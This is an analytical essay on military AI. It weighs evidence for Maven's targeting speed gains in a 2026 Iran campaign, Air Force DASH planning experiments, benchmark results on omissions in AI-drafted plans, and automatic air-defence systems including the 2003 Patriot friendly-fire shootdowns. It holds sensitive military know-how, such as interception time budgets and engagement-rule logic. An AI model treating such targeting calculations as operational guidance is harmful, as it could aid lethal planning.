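In Maven, Manson says, large language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find the targets. An analyst can question the system in ordinary English instead of building a search. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

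Targeting software also handles some of the paperwork. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, offers a tool that answers questions about uploaded documents and another that helps officials apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a notoriously slow process. CSIS learned of these tools from unpublished company documents, so the descriptions are Palantir's own. The language model has been Claude, made by Anthropic, since late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over limits on how Claude could be used, and has recruited other suppliers.

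An anonymous NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had then made it another five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) is probably describing the same fivefold gain when it reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Both daily figures measure processing capacity, and American forces in Iran never came close to striking 5,000 targets in a day.

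The bottleneck rule suggests where such gains would have to come from. If gathering data took up 97 per cent of people's time, as Drew Cukor recalled, a tenfold gain would require gathering to go about 14 times faster, which is believable when software finds the objects and puts everything on one map. But even if gathering took no time, the 3 per cent spent on analysis would limit the gain to about 33-fold. A tenfold gain multiplied by a fivefold one is fiftyfold, which would require faster analysis too. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, so the limit is only approximate. Still, once software has made gathering nearly instant, any further gain has to come from cutting the time people spend working out what the data mean, which includes Batir's examples of interpreting intent and developing plans.

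### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked alongside the soldiers in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm worse, the developers could quickly improve it.

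Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the development exercises. They report that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

If this claim about labour is right, each person did the work of a hundred, but the cell as a whole was no faster than the one in 2003. Probasco does not say how anyone measured "performance", and deliberately leaves out details of a system that is still in use. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war against people who were hiding, while the Scarlet Dragon cell had practice targets. Networks, satellites and computers improved in the twenty years between the two, so some of the labour saving would have come without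 Maven.

A fair test would run the same exercise with and without the software, using similar teams, and count errors as well as targets. No results from such a test are public. But the claimed saving is so large that it would matter even if it were badly overstated. If a cell using Maven needed 200 people to do the same work, rather than 20, the software would still have freed nine-tenths of the staff.

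Later accounts have enlarged the claim. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports that NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the older cell. By the time of the Iran war, Tech Brew was reporting that AI had "apparently" cut the job from 2,000 analysts to about 20 there, although the comparison came from an exercise held at least two years earlier.

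Another figure from Scarlet Dragon, 1,000 good decisions an hour, is a goal that Army leaders hope units will reach. Each decision means choosing or dismissing a target, and a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each. Whitworth still described this as an ambition in 2025. He also said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in a recent exercise. That claim at least covers the whole cycle, but he didn't name the unit or the targets.

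### The pace of the Iran campaign

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to achieve this and called it "using AI at scale". CSIS describes the first day's strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

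The first-day figure of 1,000 targets is the most quoted and probably the weakest evidence that software shortens the path from detection to strike, because nobody had to find 1,000 targets that day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that forces were working through a list of targets that CENTCOM had kept for years. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the United States compiled such lists over decades, with military lawyers checking them, and AI mostly helps with targets that are moving or not yet known. Maven may have helped to build or update the list before the war, and may have made it easier to match 1,000 targets with weapons in a single day.

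The pace then dropped sharply, although the same software was available throughout. The Jerusalem Post reported CENTCOM running totals of 900 targets after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72, or 300 on the second day and 500 on the third. CSIS's analysts think commanders were conserving long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. Strikes picked up between the seventh and tenth days, once Iran's air defences had been destroyed, which let aircraft fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. The campaign then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. New targets probably also came more slowly once the original list ran out, since staff had to identify, validate and plan an attack on each one.

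At the Army's hoped-for rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, staff could have decided on all 13,000 targets in 13 hours. The campaign took 38 days, and much of the difference was due to the limits of aircraft and munitions.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) gathered militaries' announcements from earlier wars, which allow a rough comparison.

| Campaign | Targets declared struck | Period | Average per day |
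|---|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, 2026 | more than 13,000 | 38 days | about 340 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days | about 480 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2024 | 12,500 | about two months | about 200 |
| Israel in Iran, 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | more than 1,000 | 52 days | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | six months | about 17 |

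Airwars warns that armies don't all count targets the same way. No common standard defines what one target is, and a single target may take several strikes, each with several bombs.

The Yemen campaign is the most useful comparison because CENTCOM ran it too and had been using Maven since at least the previous year. With the same family of software, American forces struck targets about 18 times faster in Iran. The size of the force, the number of worthwhile targets and the aims of the campaign must account for most of that difference. Israel's two slower campaigns also suggest that factors other than software affect the pace of strikes, since its forces had their own targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender, in both.

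Airwars offers some evidence on the other side. Before October 2023, air forces rarely announced more than 250 targets in a day, and in every campaign that has since gone well beyond that number, software helped choose the targets. Airwars also cites Israeli reporting that, before such software, the air force ran out of targets of military value when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. If that is right, finding targets was the slowest step in a long campaign, and software sped it up.

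Something similar may have happened in Iran. On 11 March, when about 5,500 targets had been struck, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces struck roughly 7,500 more over the next four weeks. Staff may have used Maven to find new launchers and command posts as they appeared, the task it does best. They may also have accepted targets they would have passed over in the first week. Analysts cannot distinguish between these explanations from the total alone, but they could with a breakdown of how many targets were new, how many were repeats and how staff found each one.

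Nearly everyone who vouches for Maven's effect has a stake in it. Stanley's office runs the programme, Whitworth's agency produced its vision models, and Cooper commanded the campaign. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). When Agence France-Presse asked about Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment, and Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, could write only that "it can be assumed" to have played a central role. The Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified, including its one recommendation. Manson, who has studied the programme more closely than most outsiders, reports that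 Maven is in use in Iran but says of the first thousand targets that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

### Targets and results

A high strike rate is useful only if the strikes hit the right targets and serve the purpose of the war. The first day's strikes included one on a girls' school in Minab, and a count of targets hit does not show such mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the greatest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without that check, Lewis says, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

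Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. But by July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked entering the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On this view, the software generated targets as its makers intended, but nobody had shown that striking more of them would end the war.

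Feldstein's criticism means that targets per day is a poor measure of success, much as body counts were in Vietnam. The time savings are still useful, though. A crew that gets a missile warning 20 minutes sooner is safer whatever the strategy, and a staff of 20 costs less than a staff of 2,000.

Stanley has turned to a different bottleneck, supply. After citing the 13,000 targets at a conference in September, he asked whether American supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years. He said the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of data, but not at connecting them to logistics and procurement for a war lasting 90 or 180 days.

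## How AI planners compare with human staff

Once staff have confirmed a target, someone has to plan the attack. In US Air Force experiments since 2025, software has drafted such plans in seconds, while people took a quarter of an hour. In one experiment, the best tool's plans were also sound twice as often as people's, although the test put the people at a disadvantage. The speed gain was much smaller when staff used AI tools to do a whole job, which they finished about five to seven times faster.

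### What a course of action contains

A course of action assigns forces, weapons, routes and timing to a task. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley reports an example from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the Air Force experiments. A bomber could attack from several directions, and each approach carries its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling aircraft or an attack on the enemy's air defences. Plans can also branch. A drone might look at the target first, and the force would strike or withdraw depending on what the drone saw.

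A planning program can start from constraints: the task, the deadline, the aircraft and weapons available, their range and fuel, and the known defences. It combines the options into candidate plans and discards any that break a constraint. Six aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three refuelling points give 360 combinations. A person spending a minute on each would need six hours, while a computer can check them all almost instantly. A language model instead drafts a plan from written documents, and the draft may break a constraint unless other software checks it.

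The program then scores the plans that remain. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, use a simple formula:

score = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk.

Suppose a direct attack rates 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.5 for cost and 0.6 for risk, while a longer route rates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. With one set of weights, the longer route scores higher, 0.25 to 0.18. If the commander cares more about destroying the target and changes the weights to 0.7 for effectiveness, 0.2 for cost and 0.1 for risk, the direct attack scores higher, 0.47 to 0.43. Software can do this arithmetic instantly, but someone has to decide how much risk the target is worth. Gallitelli (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that numerical scores tend to leave out morale and the enemy's reaction, and may rest on bad intelligence.

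### The DASH experiments

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, software teams build planning tools in about two weeks, and military staff try them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

In the first round, which the Air Force reported in June 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The problems ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft. With AI, the staff made decisions seven times faster, handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software made about as many errors as people did. Because the staff used AI second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

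In DASH 2, people and AI tools had to choose the best available weapon to destroy each target. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calls this 400 times faster, which compares the number of plans produced per second. The time taken to deliver a full set of plans fell by a factor of 120.

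Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and pointed to the two-week development limit. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the people's plans also contained errors. Henley adds that, in one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

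In September 2025, DASH 3 brought together seven software teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their base, investigating a strange radio signal and protecting a disabled ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the evaluators judged 48 per cent of their plans viable, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool.

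The Air Force describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes, but Ohlund also said they took less than a minute. Henley's account doesn't make clear whether the fastest tool was also the one that scored 97 per cent.

### Was DASH 3 a fair comparison?

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is the figure for people in general. Picking the best tool after seeing the scores overstates how good it is. If seven equally good tools each made 30 plans, and every plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, the top scorer would average about 93 per cent through luck. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a fairer comparison would need the other tools' scores, the best human team's score and the number of plans. The Air Force's account gives none of these.

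The test conditions also made the task harder for the human planners. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). Most knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to learn about 20 pages of new material, use unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and solve the problems within an hour under deliberate pressure. Some forgot or misremembered what they had read.

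The software worked from the same documents, but the company that made the best tool had first converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its program could use. The published planning times don't include that preparation. A force could reuse most of it until its weapons or the situation changed.

Real crises are also stressful and unfamiliar, so the test was reasonably realistic. It is good evidence that software copes with a flood of new information better than inexperienced people do, but much weaker evidence of how software would compare with an experienced staff doing familiar work.

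The scenarios may also have suited the tools. The software had trouble with weather in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation did not fully include it, and organisers manually added effects such as airfield closures. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund's team, which led the experiment, had also created the planning framework that the tools fit into, and the host unit entered its own software team.

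A plan that looks viable may also fail once an enemy responds. Vidra and colleagues tested this in 50 invented scenarios. Their plans won 92 per cent of simulated battles against a single enemy response, but 82 per cent when the enemy could choose the best of eight. Simple programs, not modern AI models, generated both sides' plans, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real planning. The result still shows that a plan can look better than it is when the test doesn't let the enemy choose its response.

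Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that forces can carry out. Even if AI drafted them instantly, the other 12 steps would take just as long. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Later trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from the first three rounds in an experiment called MASH. One tool suggested actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for them, and a third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said the tools let a team complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one had taken a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's estimate, and the team had gained a week's practice. Ohlund gave DefenseScoop only "initial trends" because the analysis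 was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Sochia's estimate is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1 and far below the 400-fold gain in DASH 2. Sochia's estimate and the DASH 1 figure are for people using the tools to do a job, while the DASH 2 figure is based on the software's plans before anyone has read them.

Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with scenarios that included changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund said it focused on game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would address one of the main weaknesses of DASH 3, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability.

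The US Army's staff college tested AI agents on mission analysis, in which staff work out what a mission requires before they draft a plan. Fourteen students took about five hours, while two students with AI agents took two, including an hour to set up the agents. The pair was only 2.5 times faster but used about four person-hours instead of 70. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) rates the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, but does not identify the raters. The AI briefing had clearer mission statements but lacked a risk assessment because of a gap in the students' instructions.

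A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division was more sceptical of AI as a planner. During a large exercise in April 2026, its staff drew up their own courses of action and used AI to analyse documents and write orders. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that this was because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, three of Bell's officers describe a planner talking through a defence for 20 minutes. Half an hour later, software had turned the transcript into a draft order.

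The brigade did not ask the software for courses of action during the exercise, so its experience doesn't show how good they would have been. Its problem also differed from those in DASH, where air planners could give the software tables of missile performance. A brigade has to judge how hills, woods and roads will affect a fight.

Some claims of speed come with even less evidence. The US Army's experimental planner, COA-GPT, is meant to cut planning time from hours or days to seconds, but Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no comparison with a human staff. Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China said their system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. At that rate, the planners would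 spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, so the human figure cannot describe careful planning.

### Polished plans that leave something out

A plan can be well written and almost entirely correct but still fail because of one wrong assumption. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a US Army War College wargame in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan and received one that looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players built on it for 30 minutes before they noticed, and even then one objected that "The machine said it was okay".

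That system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but newer models also leave things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, sets of ten to twelve planning documents and asked for a mission analysis brief. Another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that experts had written. The best model met 62 per cent of them. On average, models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that called for inference. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, and the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

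About six in ten failures were omissions. The 3,000-word limit caused some of these, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about eight points without it. The study had no human-written briefs, so 62 per cent may be better or worse than a real staff would manage.

People make hidden assumptions too, and software can expose them. In another staff college trial, an AI model acting as umpire ruled that a friendly battalion would keep 75 per cent of its strength after attacking a larger force. The staff thought this far too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model had counted the full air and artillery support in the scenario, while the staff had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. With weak support, the figure fell to 55 per cent. But Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that the model's rulings favoured the friendly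 side when students described every friendly action in detail.

Checking for such mistakes takes time that the headline speeds leave out. Suppose it takes *g* minutes to draft a batch of plans and *c* minutes to check each one, and a share *v* of them are viable. If the batch is large enough, a reviewer who checks plans until one passes will need on average about

*g* + *c*/*v* minutes.

If software drafts a plan in one minute, people take 19, and each check takes five, DASH 3's viability figures imply that software produces a sound plan in about 6 minutes and people in about 29. Software therefore completes the whole job only about five times faster, even though it drafts 19 times faster.

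A reviewer may be able to check a plan's fuel and range in five minutes, and other software can do much of that checking. Finding an omission takes longer, because the reviewer has to know what the plan should have contained. The document sets in MA-Bench run from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, so reading one would take a person between about 25 minutes and more than two and a half hours.

AI planners can also produce more plans than people have time to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Checking one company's solutions at a minute each would take more than 100 hours. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions and show people only the best few, so a ranking mistake could hide a good plan.

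Bell's staff found that their AI drafts contained invented names for boundaries and other control measures, and travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The three officers warn that any of these errors could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous. Section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to assume a draft had been checked. Each complete order still took about 23 hours.

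## Automatic engagement when there are only seconds to act

A warship's crew may have less than ten seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming missile. Since the 1980s, navies and armies have had weapons that can fire on their own in such cases. These weapons have worked well against missiles. Their best-documented failures came in 2003, when American Patriot batteries applied rules meant for missile attacks while the sky was full of friendly aircraft. AI fighter pilots and self-guiding drones, which are often discussed alongside these weapons, owe less of their value to reaction time than it might seem.

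### A ship's time budget

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it from the target's radar. It comes into view at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

distance = 4.12 (√*a* + √*m*),

where *a* is the height of the radar antenna and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, the distance is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres per second takes about 32.

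The defences themselves use up much of this time. Suppose the captain wants two chances to hit the missile, the second at least 2 km from the ship. Suppose also that the ship's interceptors average 850 metres per second, that the radar needs five seconds to establish a track, and that the crew need another five to see that a shot has missed and fire again. These are round numbers and do not describe any particular ship.

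The launch times for the faster missile can be calculated backwards from the last interception, at 2 km. Missile and interceptor fly at the same speed and meet halfway, so the interceptor for that hit must launch when the missile is 4 km away. The earlier interception happens five seconds before that launch, when the missile is 4.25 km farther out, at 8.25 km. The interceptor for it must therefore launch when the missile is 16.5 km away. The missile reaches that distance 13 seconds after it crosses the horizon, and the radar takes five of those seconds.

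| Seconds spent on | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing a track | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding whether to fire | 68 | 8 |
| Flight of the first interceptor | 5 | 10 |
| Checking the result and firing again | 5 | 5 |
| Flight of the second interceptor | 2 | 2 |
| The missile's last 2 km | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 92 | 32 |

The slower missile leaves a person more than a minute to decide, but the faster one leaves only eight seconds, or two seconds per missile if four arrive together. A captain who settles for a single shot has about 23 seconds to think, but more missiles get through. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, 30 per cent of missiles get past one shot and 9 per cent get past two.

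A ship can gain time through earlier detection as well as faster decisions. A radar aircraft at 1,000 metres could detect the same missile 140 km away, or 164 seconds before impact at the higher speed. But the aircraft has to be in the air at the right moment, and the ship needs a data link to it and interceptors that can use its measurements.

On 30 January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and a nautical mile in about six.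 The official who confirmed the incident would not say why the ship had used its gun instead of a longer-range weapon, so it is unclear whether late detection, a slow decision or a missed shot accounted for the other 37 seconds.

The Houthis also fired ballistic missiles at ships, which nobody had done before. These missiles fly so high that radar can detect them from much further away, but they are also far faster. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of another destroyer, USS Carney, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

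### Rules that crews set in advance

Phalanx is the simplest of the automatic weapons. Its radar detects an approaching object, and its computer uses the object's speed and course to work out whether it threatens the ship. Phalanx then tracks the object, aims and fires a rotating-barrelled gun, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. It can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* lists a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing. In automatic mode, Phalanx can do all of this without anyone approving the target, because the human decision comes earlier, when the crew switch that mode on.

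A gun that reaches only a mile or so can do limited harm by mistake. Aegis, which controls the longer-range missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area, and its radar can track more than 100 objects. Crews therefore write narrower rules for it. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, describes these "doctrine statements" as if-then conditions on an object's position, altitude, speed, course, identity and reply to an electronic challenge. A hypothetical statement might tell Aegis to engage any airborne object that is below 30 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship and silent when challenged. Each added condition spares some harmless aircraft, but it may also exempt a missile that behaves unexpectedly.

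The crew write these statements before a deployment, using intelligence about the missiles they are likely to meet, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. This work takes a good deal of human judgment, weeks before anyone fires. Aegis can then act on the statements by itself, but in normal American practice a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch stops missiles from leaving their launchers until a person turns it. Moving from human approval to human supervision therefore requires changing settings and turning a key, but no new technology.

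Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and found that they did not trust the system to fire unsupervised. They were unsure how the doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that rough weather and nearby coastlines can make radar show objects that are not there or miss ones that are. Montgomery accepts these weaknesses but thinks the habit of requiring approval has become dangerous, and illustrates this with a fictional destroyer that waits for permission and sinks. The fictional crew have less than five seconds, which is less than the time budget above allows. But the budget supports the general point for fast missiles, since a ten-second approval leaves the ship no time for a second shot.

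Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Very little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly. Hawley's main objection is that its automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can adjust what it does.

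When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came in too fast for them to manage each step by hand. The apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles convinced the Army that it could rely on the mode generally.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that at machine speed even a nominal right of approval becomes a time-limited veto. That is true of the eight-second case but much less true of the 68-second one. The study also gives too little weight to the control a crew exercises beforehand by choosing the sector, the kinds of target and the hours in which a weapon may fire. American policy allows this kind of control. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and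 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that it does not require a person in or on the loop throughout an attack. He adds that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

However, rules set in advance work only as well as people can predict the situations in which they will apply. They suit a ship in open water, where an object skimming the waves towards it at high speed is almost certainly a missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, says in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* that a defensive system that a supervisor can turn off is far less risky than a weapon that searches for targets unsupervised.

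### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas protected by Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight certain interceptions and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage. But American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in all, and the other two were friendly aircraft, with the loss of three airmen.

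Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent an identification challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

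*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, explains why a Patriot battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's programmers had based their definition of such missiles on examples from all over the world, so it was very broad, and the descending Tornado fitted it. A friendly identification reply would have overridden the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery couldn't challenge the aircraft on a second, unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. Caplin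 (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

The crew fired the missile themselves, so having a human make the decision did not prevent the accident. All they could see came from the same radar, computer and transponder challenge that had produced the mistake. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for Patriot to reclassify it.

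Two days later a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it, destroying the radar but hurting nobody.

As a precaution, commanders had by then put the launchers on standby while leaving the batteries in automatic mode, which gave officers time for a second look before any missile could launch. In early April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker to look for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004), was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

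An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The precaution meant that an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer had a few seconds to notice.

The Defense Science Board identified three broad failings. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, ships and radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's largely automatic procedures, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

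Patriot made two mistaken shots in 41,000 friendly sorties, or about one in every 20,000, which would be an excellent error rate for almost any classifier. But friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all the shots. This is the same base-rate problem as in the example of the road full of lorries. To bring the share down to 1 per cent, Patriot would have had to make only one mistake in about 450,000 sorties. Many sorties never came near a battery, so the error rate for aircraft that did was higher.

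The Army had ample warning of Patriot's problems. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but that this information did not reach the crews' training. The crews' culture stressed "trusting the system without question", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had described the likely problems in a 1992 working paper, and an investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong.

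People disagreed about the remedy. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended that crews operate the system manually, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. Hawley agrees that soldiers should make the final decision, but he doubts that putting someone at the console achieves this, because people are poor at keeping watch. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He wants crews to have long experience of hard and unusual cases, and to learn when the system tends to be wrong.

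Taking away the machine's authority also had a drawback. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's judgment the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. As of 2017, crews were learning to question the system's labels, but Hawley reported that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

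None of this shows that people would have done better in general. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, a US Navy ship mistook a friendly F/A-18 for a Houthi missile in December 2024. The article's title refers to the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 is suspected of shooting them down. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that an American pilot ejected near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026 after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Investigators have not said what part software played in that case. Comparing people with automatic systems would require knowing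 how many friendly aircraft each had the chance to shoot at, and no military publishes that.

### AI pilots

Pilots in a dogfight make split-second decisions for minutes on end. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. Heron Systems, a small company, had trained the winning program by trial and error in simulation. The program then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who flew using a virtual-reality headset.

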